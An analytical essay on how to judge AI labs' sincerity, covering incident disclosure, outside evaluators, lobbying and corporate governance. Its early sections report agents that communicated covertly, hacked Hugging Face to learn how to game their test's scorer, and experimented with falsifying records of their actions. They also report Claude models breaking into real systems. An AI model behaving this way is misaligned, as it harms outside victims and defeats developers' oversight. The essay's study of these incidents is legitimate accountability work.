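The number of failures a lab reports is weak evidence by itself, because a lab that discloses four incidents may have had four or forty. A better method is to take the incidents that outsiders discovered on their own and count how many the lab had already reported. If victims and journalists find five and the lab had disclosed four of them, it probably discloses most of its failures. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake similarly, by marking some and seeing how many marked ones turn up in the next catch. The estimate is very rough with so few incidents. It also overstates how much the lab discloses, because the incidents that outsiders find most easily are the ones the lab has most reason to disclose.

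### How the Hugging Face incident came out

Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack on its own systems, and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. It had already told the police, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI announced five days later that its models had carried out the attack. Most of the dates below come from the technical report OpenAI published in August.

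| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and sees agents reaching the internet against the rules |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alarm; on-call staff trace it to a hacking test and advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken control of an internal software server, and shut the server down |
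| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity on its own network |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects it to Hugging Face and tells the company |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

OpenAI disclosed its role two days after detecting the incident, which is fast, but it had little hope of keeping that role secret. Hugging Face was already reconstructing the attack, and any of the agents' roughly 17,600 actions (Fortune, 2026) might have contained a clue. If a sincere lab would have come forward with probability 0.95 and an insincere one with probability 0.75, the disclosure has a likelihood ratio of about 1.3 and raises an observer's confidence that OpenAI is sincere from 50% to 56%. Silence, if discovered later, would have lowered it from 50% to 17%.

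The first statement was accurate but flattering to OpenAI. OpenAI (2026) presented the incident as a partnership with Hugging Face, called its test environment "highly isolated" and wrote that its own security team had discovered the activity. It acknowledged that Hugging Face had disclosed the attack first but didn't mention the warnings in May and June, which its investigators may not yet have connected to the attack. Other AI executives publicly pressed for more information, and Fortune (2026) reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dodged journalists' questions two days after the announcement. OpenAI then promised a full technical report.

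That report is better evidence of good faith than the July statement because it disclosed that OpenAI's on-call staff let the June test continue, which Hugging Face's records could never have shown. OpenAI also admitted that the leaders responsible for handling incidents had not understood the significance of the message board, and that "some early signals" could have led to an earlier response. But some of this might have leaked anyway, since many employees knew about it, and the admission is mild. Mowshowitz (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, found "a distinct lack of self-reflection" in OpenAI's account, especially about its safety culture and how its staff made decisions.

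### METR's investigation

OpenAI also let outsiders examine what its agents had done. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at its offices between 29 July and 16 August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated from one another but found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to learn how to trick the program that scored their test. Some also experimented with falsifying records of their own actions.

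METR and OpenAI had agreed on seven questions in advance. Six were about which models took part, what their instructions were and how they behaved. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the design of the test had contributed to the incident. The agreement excluded the earlier incidents during training, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its handling of the incident and its plans to prevent another. METR could therefore establish what the agents had done, but not whether OpenAI's staff should have stopped them in June, a question on which the public has only OpenAI's own account.

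Within those limits OpenAI was cooperative. It first gave METR about 285 transcripts of agents at work, which its staff had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. When METR pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited the investigators back twice and gave them nearly 1,200 transcripts chosen by a broader search. To check for missing material, METR picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. It concluded that it had transcripts for the agents behind well over 95% of the traffic. OpenAI could have ended the investigation after the first two days, so its decision to extend it is some evidence of good faith.

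METR disclosed several weaknesses in its investigation. The transcripts were so long that METR had to delegate most of the reading to AI agents. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack, and METR couldn't rule out that they had lied. It also couldn't question the main model involved, because OpenAI had restricted access to it. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, and it allowed only thirty direct quotations of the agents' reasoning. METR wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

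METR knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and it admitted in a footnote that this had affected its judgement calls during drafting and redaction. It stands by its conclusions, but any evaluator that needs a lab's permission to return is under the same pressure, which makes a favourable report less informative. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that a lab has a serious undisclosed problem. If an evaluator with full access would report such a problem 90% of the time, a clean report lowers the chance to about 4%. If the evaluator's wish to be invited back reduces that 90% to 60%, a clean report lowers the chance only to about 15%.

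According to The Decoder, METR has also said that a fuller investigation would need to trace the misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether the developer's planned remedies would work. This could take weeks or months.

### Anthropic's disclosures and the German website

Anthropic disclosed four break-ins by its Claude models between 30 July and 9 September. The first disclosure came nine days after OpenAI's, when reporters and customers had an obvious reason to ask other labs about similar incidents. The disclosures are therefore weaker evidence of good faith than they would have been in June. To weigh each one, an observer needs to know when Anthropic's staff learned of the break-in and who told them. A lab that searches its old records after a competitor's scandal and reports what it finds deserves more credit than one that discloses a break-in just after the victim complains.

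Anthropic's September assessment of the four incidents, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, explains that the instructions told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic judged that the models had also misbehaved, because they discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, though it could have blamed everything on the configuration. That is awkward to admit about a product, and nobody could have learned it from the victims' records alone. Anthropic also found no attempt at concealment, but that conclusion is more convenient for the company, which was judging its own models. British government testers reported a separate case that is not among the four.

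In September, Reuters reported that a model had hijacked a German website, an incident nobody had previously made public. A developer earns almost no credit for confirming what reporters already know. Its earlier silence counts against it only if it knew about the incident, and counts less if it had promptly told the website's owner and was still investigating. The owner could help settle this by saying who first got in touch, and when.

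### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

An evaluator who sees only a finished model can't catch failures like these. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face incident arose inside the company, long before any release. An embedded evaluator works inside the lab and can look at monitoring records, internal decisions and models still in training. Amodei promised in a September essay to admit such evaluators, and Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI.

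Anthropic acted first, announcing in October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. The team has six members with nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

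OpenAI's agreements followed in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations. Apollo Research will look for signs that models covertly work against their developers. METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which models learn from rewards) and will set its own priorities within that run. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will assess OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers but also plans to publish findings. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the evaluators to delay publication.

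| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Promised as ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Employee-like | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models and selected internal tests |
| Lab's control over publication | No veto; can require narrow redactions | Can request redactions of confidential facts, but not because a finding is unfavourable | Can request redactions; no results on models used only inside OpenAI |
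| What the evaluator can disclose about its limits | Whether redactions affected its findings | How redactions and refusals affected its conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI refused |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that its staff will have access to at least one model used only inside OpenAI but can publish results only about released models. This restriction matters because an internal model caused most of the damage to Hugging Face. The full report will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. The people it sends also need OpenAI's approval, a requirement OpenAI can justify on security grounds but could also use to exclude a critic.

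Apollo Research accepted an unusual condition about conversations with OpenAI staff. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo can't publish anything an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo establishes it independently. This could prevent honest misunderstandings, but it also lets OpenAI block a damaging statement by declining to confirm it. If OpenAI does decline, Apollo can report the refusal.

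Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements, noting that nobody was forcing OpenAI to make them, but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access Altman had pledged. The agreements were not entirely voluntary, though, because both labs had signed a White House accord that committed them to working with outside evaluators or auditors, and a White House body had set the end of 2026 as the deadline for hiring auditors. Having an evaluator was therefore weak evidence of good faith by November. The terms are better evidence, because a lab could satisfy the accord while offering much less access than Anthropic did.

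### What METR has published from inside Anthropic

Two months before the announcement, METR began working inside Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up AI development. Between 12 August and 29 October, its staff did the equivalent of two and a half full-time jobs and held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, though it would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

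METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses in a notice at the top that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic explained that the removed details could help other developers go faster. That is a respectable reason for a company that wants the industry to slow down, but a company protecting its commercial secrets would want the same redactions. Redactions on this scale are hard to call narrow, except perhaps in purpose. Even so, METR could state its main conclusions freely, disclose the extent of the redactions, and list which kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss. An arrangement that existed only for show would probably not have allowed that notice.

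METR also compared the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with the private one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the difference. The public version put the speed-up of Anthropic's research at "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just under 2 and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. A doubling matters because Anthropic's scaling policy uses a doubled pace of progress as one sign of a highly capable model.

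The public sentence was true, and Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. But the sentence left readers more reassured than Anthropic's own analysts were. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The episode counts slightly against Anthropic's candour in August, and more clearly in favour of its decision to let METR see the private version and publish the comparison.

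OpenAI's embedded assessments had barely begun by early December, so they had produced nothing comparable. But OpenAI has allowed some unflattering findings to be published. METR lists an October report on OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents, in which two outside researchers spent three weeks looking for weaknesses and found several new ones. Anthropic allowed a similar exercise in March, with a similar result.

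### How independent are the evaluators?

METR takes no payment from the labs for these assessments and is funded by donations. It refuses donations made by employees of the leading AI companies or at their direction. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so no lab could easily bankrupt it. But the labs do give METR free use of their models, and METR used about $400,000 worth in six days at OpenAI alone. A lab could hurt METR more by withdrawing access than by withholding money.

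Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Gyges quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. An accountant with ties like these might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also argues that METR has too few people, and no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR's November reports show that evaluators with such ties can still publish awkward findings, but they don't answer the point about authority, which applies just as much to OpenAI. OpenAI's pilots end on fixed dates, so it could decline to renew them without having to expel anyone.

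Commercial evaluators have a different conflict of interest. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announces that Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up evaluation. Accenture earns money by helping businesses use AI, so it benefits when they trust the technology. Goodfire may have shown more independence. Mowshowitz relays a report that it turned down OpenAI's offer to buy it for more than $5 billion, because it thought it could be more valuable on its own. Still, Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's project looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI.

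### The comparison with bank examiners

Amodei compared embedded evaluators with the government supervisors who work inside some banks. The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency keeps examiners on site at the largest national banks. Like METR's staff, they see internal records, talk to employees and spend months learning how the business works instead of relying on a brief inspection.

METR lacks the power of bank examiners. A bank can't end its examiners' access, and compulsory fees fund their work, so it can't give lenient examiners more money or strict ones less. If they find dangerous practices, the agency can order the bank to stop, fine it or remove its managers. METR can only publish its findings, and Anthropic could end its access at any time, though Anthropic would have to explain why. METR is more open than the examiners, whose reports are confidential by law, so a bank's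 customers may never learn that an examiner was worried.

Legal authority isn't enough either. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on its London office's trades, although the comptroller's office had dozens of examiners inside the bank. The examiners had the right to ask for the relevant records but did not understand the danger in time. Six people inside a lab that runs thousands of AI agents face the same difficulty on a larger scale.

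### What a sham arrangement would look like

To outsiders, a sham arrangement would at first look like a real one. The lab would invite respected evaluators, give them office space and describe their access in generous terms. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) names three reasons such work could achieve little: evaluators might lack the access they need, have too few resources, or produce findings that have little effect on the lab's decisions. The first two problems should show up in the evaluators' reports. The third is harder to see, because a lab can welcome the findings and still release the model on the date it had already chosen.

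A lab that admitted outside evaluators only for show would also choose which questions they could study. It would let them examine how a model behaved but never how managers responded to a warning. OpenAI set the same limit in August. Doing so once is understandable in a hurried investigation, but if OpenAI's fuller assessments in 2027 still exclude its managers' decisions, the limit will look deliberate.

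Several documents due in the next few months could expose a sham. Transluce has promised to publish what access it requested and what OpenAI refused. Apollo Research can report every employee statement that OpenAI declined to confirm. A few refusals would mean little, since some requests will be excessive, but a refusal on the central question of an assessment would be strong evidence against the lab. A long delay to a critical report would also be strong evidence if a favourable one had come out on time.

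Heavy redaction is harder to interpret, because a sincere lab with valuable secrets would also redact heavily. Anthropic could reduce the doubt by letting a second evaluator that doesn't want future access read the redacted evidence and judge whether each redaction was necessary. OpenAI already plans to give Transluce's full report to the foundation's safety committee, but the committee's members sit on the board of the foundation, which controls the company.

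The clearest test of a lab's sincerity will come after an evaluator publishes something that costs the lab money, such as a finding that a model isn't ready for release. A sincere lab might dispute the finding, but it would keep the evaluator and explain what it had changed. If a lab instead lets the agreement lapse a few weeks later and hires a friendlier firm, outsiders will have good reason to think the arrangement was for show. An evaluator can also expose a sham by quitting and explaining why, but only if its contract lets it describe the conditions it worked under.

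## Accepting limits from law and corporate structure

Anthropic can end METR's access at any time, and it withdrew its promise to pause before the promise had led to a pause. A lab that wants outsiders to rely on it can instead accept a limit it cannot remove, by supporting a law or giving someone else authority over the company. Both tie the lab's hands in Fearon's sense, but a court or a board of trustees holds the lab to its commitment, rather than voters. Labs help write the laws and charters that bind them, however, so an observer has to look at what they asked for as well as what they accepted.

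### California's SB 1047

In May 2023 Altman told a Senate committee that the government should license the most powerful models. That July Amodei asked senators for mandatory tests and audits at regular points during training, and said models should have to pass before release. A year later California's legislature was considering a milder law, SB 1047. Developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would have had to follow a written safety plan, be able to shut a model down and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year. Early versions of the bill would also have let the state sue a careless developer before anyone was hurt.

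OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047. In an August 2024 letter, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that the bill would slow innovation and drive people out of the state, and that Congress should make such rules instead. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, replied that the letter did not criticise any of its provisions. Wanting a federal law is reasonable, since one national rule is easier to follow than fifty state ones. But Congress was not close to passing one, so a lab that wanted no law at all could have sent the same letter.

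Anthropic's position was less clear. In July 2024 it offered to support the bill if legislators changed it. It wanted California to punish companies for causing a catastrophe, not for taking too few precautions, and it opposed a new state agency with power to set standards. It argued that nobody knew the best practices yet, and that applying its own scaling policy to one product launch had "uncovered many ambiguities". By Mikhail Samin's count, legislators met five of its requests in full and three in part, and refused one. Amodei then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that Anthropic wasn't certain. The company never formally endorsed the bill. Newsom vetoed it in September.

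Samin, who in a 2025 post accused Anthropic's leaders of misleading people, says the company was trying to defeat the bill. He points out that some of Anthropic's amendments would have given every committee in the legislature another chance to stop it. Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, called this "a cynical procedural move". Anthropic replied that it wanted to refocus the bill on the safety of the most advanced models. Samin also says that Anthropic lobbied hard against requiring cloud companies to identify their customers, a rule that would barely have affected Anthropic but would have burdened its investor Amazon.

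The final letter looks like a compromise between people who disagreed. Anthropic could have joined OpenAI, Google and Meta in opposing the bill if it had wanted to defeat it, and Samin accepts that its letter did more good than silence. But the letter's subject line didn't include the word "support", which Anthropic could have added if it had wanted the bill to become law. The governor's staff sort letters by the position given in the subject line. Anthropic's July letter had stated its position there, so the company knew the convention.

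### The laws that passed

California tried again in 2025 with SB 53, which dropped the audits. The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents to the state and protect some whistleblowers. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt from its heaviest duties. Anthropic endorsed the bill on 8 September, three weeks before Newsom signed it.

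Anthropic gave up little with the endorsement, because it already published a framework. The fines are also small, at up to $1 million per violation, which Anthropic takes in about every eight minutes at its revenue for the third quarter of 2026. Still, the company gave up the freedom to quietly ignore the framework it publishes.

OpenAI did not endorse SB 53 before it passed. In August 2025 it asked Newsom to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the European Union's code of practice or an agreement with a federal testing body. This would have spared companies duplicate paperwork but also let them choose which set of rules to follow.

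That month OpenAI also served a subpoena on Nathan Calvin of Encode, a small advocacy group that was campaigning for the bill. According to Calvin, it demanded his private messages about SB 53. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was funding its critics. Encode had filed a brief in Musk's lawsuit, so OpenAI had some reason to ask, but that hardly explains a demand for messages about the bill. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great". The subpoena is stronger evidence against OpenAI's good faith on regulation than its letter to Newsom, because a lab with honest objections to a bill can state them without seeking its opponents' correspondence.

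Anthropic drew a similar complaint over New York's RAISE Act. The legislature passed the act in June 2025, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy, warned that large fines for technical violations were "a real risk to smaller companies". The act applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power. Alex Bores, the Assembly member who sponsored it, called the warning misleading, and Samin calls it a lie. Clark might have meant companies that are small only compared with Google, but few readers would have understood the phrase that way. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after cutting the fines by 90% and bringing it close to California's law. Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed that version.

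### Federal pre-emption

Congress can override a state law that limits a lab, which is called pre-emption. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to give companies relief from state laws if they work voluntarily with the federal government. That spring Congress considered a ten-year ban on most state regulation of AI. Amodei opposed the ban in the *New York Times*, and in July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it.

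Both companies say they would prefer one federal standard. Supporting one counts as accepting a limit only if the standard is in place before state laws are removed. Amodei proposed that Congress first require developers to disclose their safety practices, and that this standard could then replace state laws. A ban on state laws without a federal standard would have removed the states' rules without replacing them.

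Samin objects that even Amodei's version was a retreat. Amodei wrote that state laws should also be "narrowly focused on transparency", which would rule out the compulsory audits he had asked senators for in 2023. The objection is fair, though Amodei may have been asking for what he thought a hostile Congress could accept. Samin also reports that Clark pressed Congressman Jay Obernolte for pre-emption in December 2024, but no published document confirms this. If Clark asked for pre-emption with no federal standard attached, that request would contradict what Anthropic said in public six months later.

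### Money for candidates

Disclosed lobbying budgets don't reveal much about motive. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024 and Anthropic $720,000, and each spent about $3 million in 2025. But the disclosure forms only list topics, not what the lobbyists asked for. Political donations are more informative because the recipients take sides.

In August 2025, a political committee called Leading the Future launched with more than $100 million in pledges. Its main backers included Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI. The committee had raised $125 million by the end of the year. It wants a single national policy and opposes what it calls a patchwork of state laws. Its first target was Bores, who was running for Congress.

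In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards and is led by two former members of Congress, one from each party. An affiliated committee soon bought advertisements for Bores. OpenAI's president and Anthropic were therefore funding groups on opposite sides of the same primary.

Brockman describes his donations as personal, and OpenAI had welcomed the act that Bores sponsored. Critics can fairly ask whether the donations or the company's statement reflects its real position. A company cannot easily stop its president from spending his own money, but its other leaders could say publicly that they disagree with how he spends it. If they don't, his spending should count as stronger evidence of the company's position than its statement, because the spending was far more expensive.

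Anthropic's gift was small for a company with its revenue, and it may have increased the company's influence as well as safety. But it also irritated an administration that was already threatening the company. A purely commercial lab would more likely have given to both parties' leaders, or to the larger committee, whose policies would have saved it money.

### Regulatory capture or evasion

In October 2025 Clark published an essay about his hopes and fears about AI. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also said it was mainly responsible for a "frenzy" of state regulation that was hurting start-ups. Amodei answered a week later that SB 53 exempted smaller companies, that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, and that the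 company had always preferred a federal standard. Sacks challenged the labs again in September 2026, when they called for slower development.

The theory behind the charge is sound. A lab that earns billions can easily absorb a $5 million annual audit that would ruin a start-up earning $10 million. An established company can therefore gain from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule raises its rivals' costs proportionally more.

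Labs complain that they are criticized whether they support a law or oppose it. People like Sacks call their support regulatory capture, and people like Samin call their opposition evasion. These accusations mostly come from different people with different evidence, so they aren't unfair in the way they would be if the same person made both. They also undermine each other, because Anthropic can't have been both evading regulation by working to weaken SB 1047, as Samin claims, and driving the states' regulatory frenzy, as Sacks claims.

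Three questions help to separate sincere support from capture:

- Would the rule make the lab do something expensive that it doesn't already do?
- Does it exempt small competitors?
- Did the lab support it while it could still pass or fail?

| Proposal | New burden on leading labs | Small developers exempt? | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing (2023) | Heavy | No bill existed | Asked for compulsory testing | Asked for licences |
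| SB 1047 (2024) | Moderate, including audits | Yes, by training cost | Asked for changes, then gave lukewarm approval | Opposed |
| SB 53 (2025) | Light | Mostly, by revenue | Endorsed before passage | Asked for substitutes |
| RAISE Act as passed (June 2025) | Moderate, with large fines | Yes, by computing cost | Criticised | Did not endorse |
| RAISE Act as signed (December 2025) | Light | Mostly, by revenue | Welcomed | Welcomed |

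The exemptions are a serious problem for Sacks's account. A lab that wanted to crush start-ups would have lobbied against the exemptions, or at least complained. Anthropic instead cited SB 53's exemption in its own defence.

Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 is moderately good evidence of good faith because the bill could still have failed at the time. If a sincere lab would have endorsed it at that stage with probability 0.7 and an insincere one with probability 0.35, an observer who initially gave each lab a 50% chance of being sincere should raise that to 67% for Anthropic and lower it to about 32% for OpenAI, which had not endorsed the bill. Both changes would be smaller for an observer who thinks that sincere people often object to state regulation.

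But the table also fits a less flattering account than either Sacks's or Samin's, that the labs wanted predictable rules they could already meet. Both asked for heavy rules when no legislature was about to impose any, resisted moderate ones, and accepted light ones. A lab would provide evidence against this account if it lobbied for a bill that would force it to change its own conduct, after a committee had taken up the bill and competitors had begun to fight it. Amodei's new legislative proposals in 2026 could provide such a test.

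### OpenAI's nonprofit

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. When it created a business in 2019 to raise money, it left the nonprofit's board in control, with a duty to humanity instead of to investors. On 17 November 2023 the board used that control to dismiss Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Many of them were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

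People often cite OpenAI's reinstatement of Sam Altman in 2023, days after the board fired him, as proof that safety oversight gives way to money. The board did give way to staff and investors who had a lot of money at stake, but it is doubtful that it fired him over safety. An independent review found that the cause was a breakdown in trust, not a concern about safety (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*).

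In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that its nonprofit give up control of the business in return for shares. It abandoned the plan the following May after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Under the restructuring it completed in October 2025, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the business and can appoint and remove all its directors. The business became a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a stated public purpose against its shareholders' interests.

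An agreement with California's attorney general also lets the foundation's safety committee halt a model's release even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. Within the company, Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release, so the committee is the main body that could overrule him. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined that board in September 2026, can attend the company's board meetings but not vote.

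Most other directors are less separate from the company. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement protects the mission better than earlier proposals would have. But many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, where, she said, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". In their foundation role, these directors supervise decisions they helped make on the company's board.

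The new powers are a real limit, and OpenAI can't drop them as easily as Anthropic dropped its pause, because it agreed to them with a public official. They can protect the public well, but they are poor evidence of good faith because OpenAI had to accept them. It first tried to end the nonprofit's control, and kept it only after officials who could block the restructuring objected.

### Anthropic's trust

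Anthropic voluntarily created its Long-Term Benefit Trust. In 2023 it gave the trustees a special class of shares, Class T, that can't earn them money but lets them elect directors. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that the number of directors they could elect would rise gradually. That number has since reached four of the seven. The trust was meant to fill a gap left by Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation, which allows directors to consider the public's interests but gives the public no way to replace them.

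For most of 2026, the trust did not have all four of its directors on Anthropic's board. The fourth took office in April, but Jay Kreps, one of the other three, resigned in May. The blogger loops (2026) notes in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the trust had still not replaced him in early October. His resignation left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, including the chief executive, Amodei, who had the casting vote in a tie. For at least four months, therefore, the trust's directors could not outvote the other three without winning over one of them.

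Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing it had to make first, describes five classes of stock:

| Class | Who holds it | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| T | The trust, one share | Elects and removes a majority of directors |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders, one share | 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the other directors |
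| A | The public, founders and others | The remaining 49.9% |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A vote on certain limited matters |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | No vote unless the law requires one |

Public shareholders can't outvote Anthropic's founders even by voting together, and selling more stock doesn't dilute the founders' share, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. If most of the founders can't agree how to use the share, its votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Four of the seven founders can therefore decide most shareholder votes today, and two could if only three remained. The share expires after 90 days with fewer than three founders at the company.

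Under the filing, Anthropic's trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, so they work mainly by choosing directors and giving advice (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). The trust can also block major decisions, according to a *Wall Street Journal* article translated in Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), but a few days before the filing Anthropic had not disclosed the terms. It is unclear who would decide whether to release a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, a law professor who studied the prospectus, told Stokel-Walker that he had found no explicit rule giving that decision to the board.

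### Who can overrule the trust

When Anthropic announced the trust, it said that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, but it didn't publish the size of that majority. Anthropic's charter contains no such override. loops found that the charter lets the company convert the trust's share to ordinary stock only if the trust agrees, and inferred that any override must be in the trust's own agreement, which was still secret in October.

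Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. A similar alliance between a chief executive and his staff defeated OpenAI's board in 2023, but at Anthropic it would have a formal vote. Many employees own stock, so their savings would be at risk if the trust tried to delay a valuable model.

The employees' vote could also protect the trust, since the founders can't remove its powers alone. Employees who joined out of concern about AI might refuse to help them. The outcome would depend on who works there at the time of the dispute, and a company that grows quickly will employ more people who joined for other reasons.

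The trustees' independence is also uncertain. They have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors, but the founders helped select the first trustees. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California judge, left the trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. His move proves nothing about how he behaved as a trustee. But trustees who know that a senior job may follow have a reason to stay on good terms with management. Anthropic could remove that incentive by barring trustees from working at the company for a few years after they leave the trust.

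By late October the four remaining trustees were a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. Mowshowitz thinks they look like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". They could hire experts, but may still find it hard to contradict a chief executive who knows far more about the technology than they do.

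Anthropic's other arrangements are mixed evidence of good faith. Its board has a safety and risk committee of two outside directors, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on KSL. But Anthropic is using an exemption from stock-exchange rules, which would otherwise require its nominating and governance committee to be independent, to give a seat on that committee to Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario Amodei's sister.

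### Would an insincere company have built this?

Founders of technology companies, such as Mark Zuckerberg at Meta, often keep control when they sell shares, whether or not they worry about catastrophe. The founders' share at Anthropic is therefore almost no evidence of good faith, with a likelihood ratio of about 1. It protects Anthropic from investors who want faster releases, but it would equally protect founders who wanted faster releases.

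The founders' pledge to give away 80% of their stock is better evidence, since it reduces what they gain from putting money first. Each founder owns about 240 million shares, roughly 1.4% of the company. At the $1.5 trillion valuation KSL gives, a decision that lowered Anthropic's value by a tenth would cost a founder about $2.1 billion before the gifts and $430 million after them. The remaining incentive is much weaker but still large, and the reduction depends on when they give the shares away.

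The trust is the part an insincere company would have been least likely to create, because it gave outsiders a majority of the board's seats, which ordinary founders would have kept. But such a company might have accepted the risk of losing control if it expected to choose agreeable trustees and kept a way to overrule them.

In "Unless its governance changes, Anthropic is untrustworthy", Samin argues that employees should assume Anthropic's leaders will do what they want when it matters most. He says the leaders have already abandoned promises under competitive pressure, that their need for money will keep that pressure up, and that the trust and the board are too weak or too poorly informed to resist it. Some people close to the leadership told him that the written safety policy had little influence on real decisions. Samin added that a secret agreement with investors might prevent the trust's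 directors from dismissing the chief executive, and he found no sign that Reed Hastings, the Netflix co-founder whom the trust put on the board, cared about catastrophic risk.

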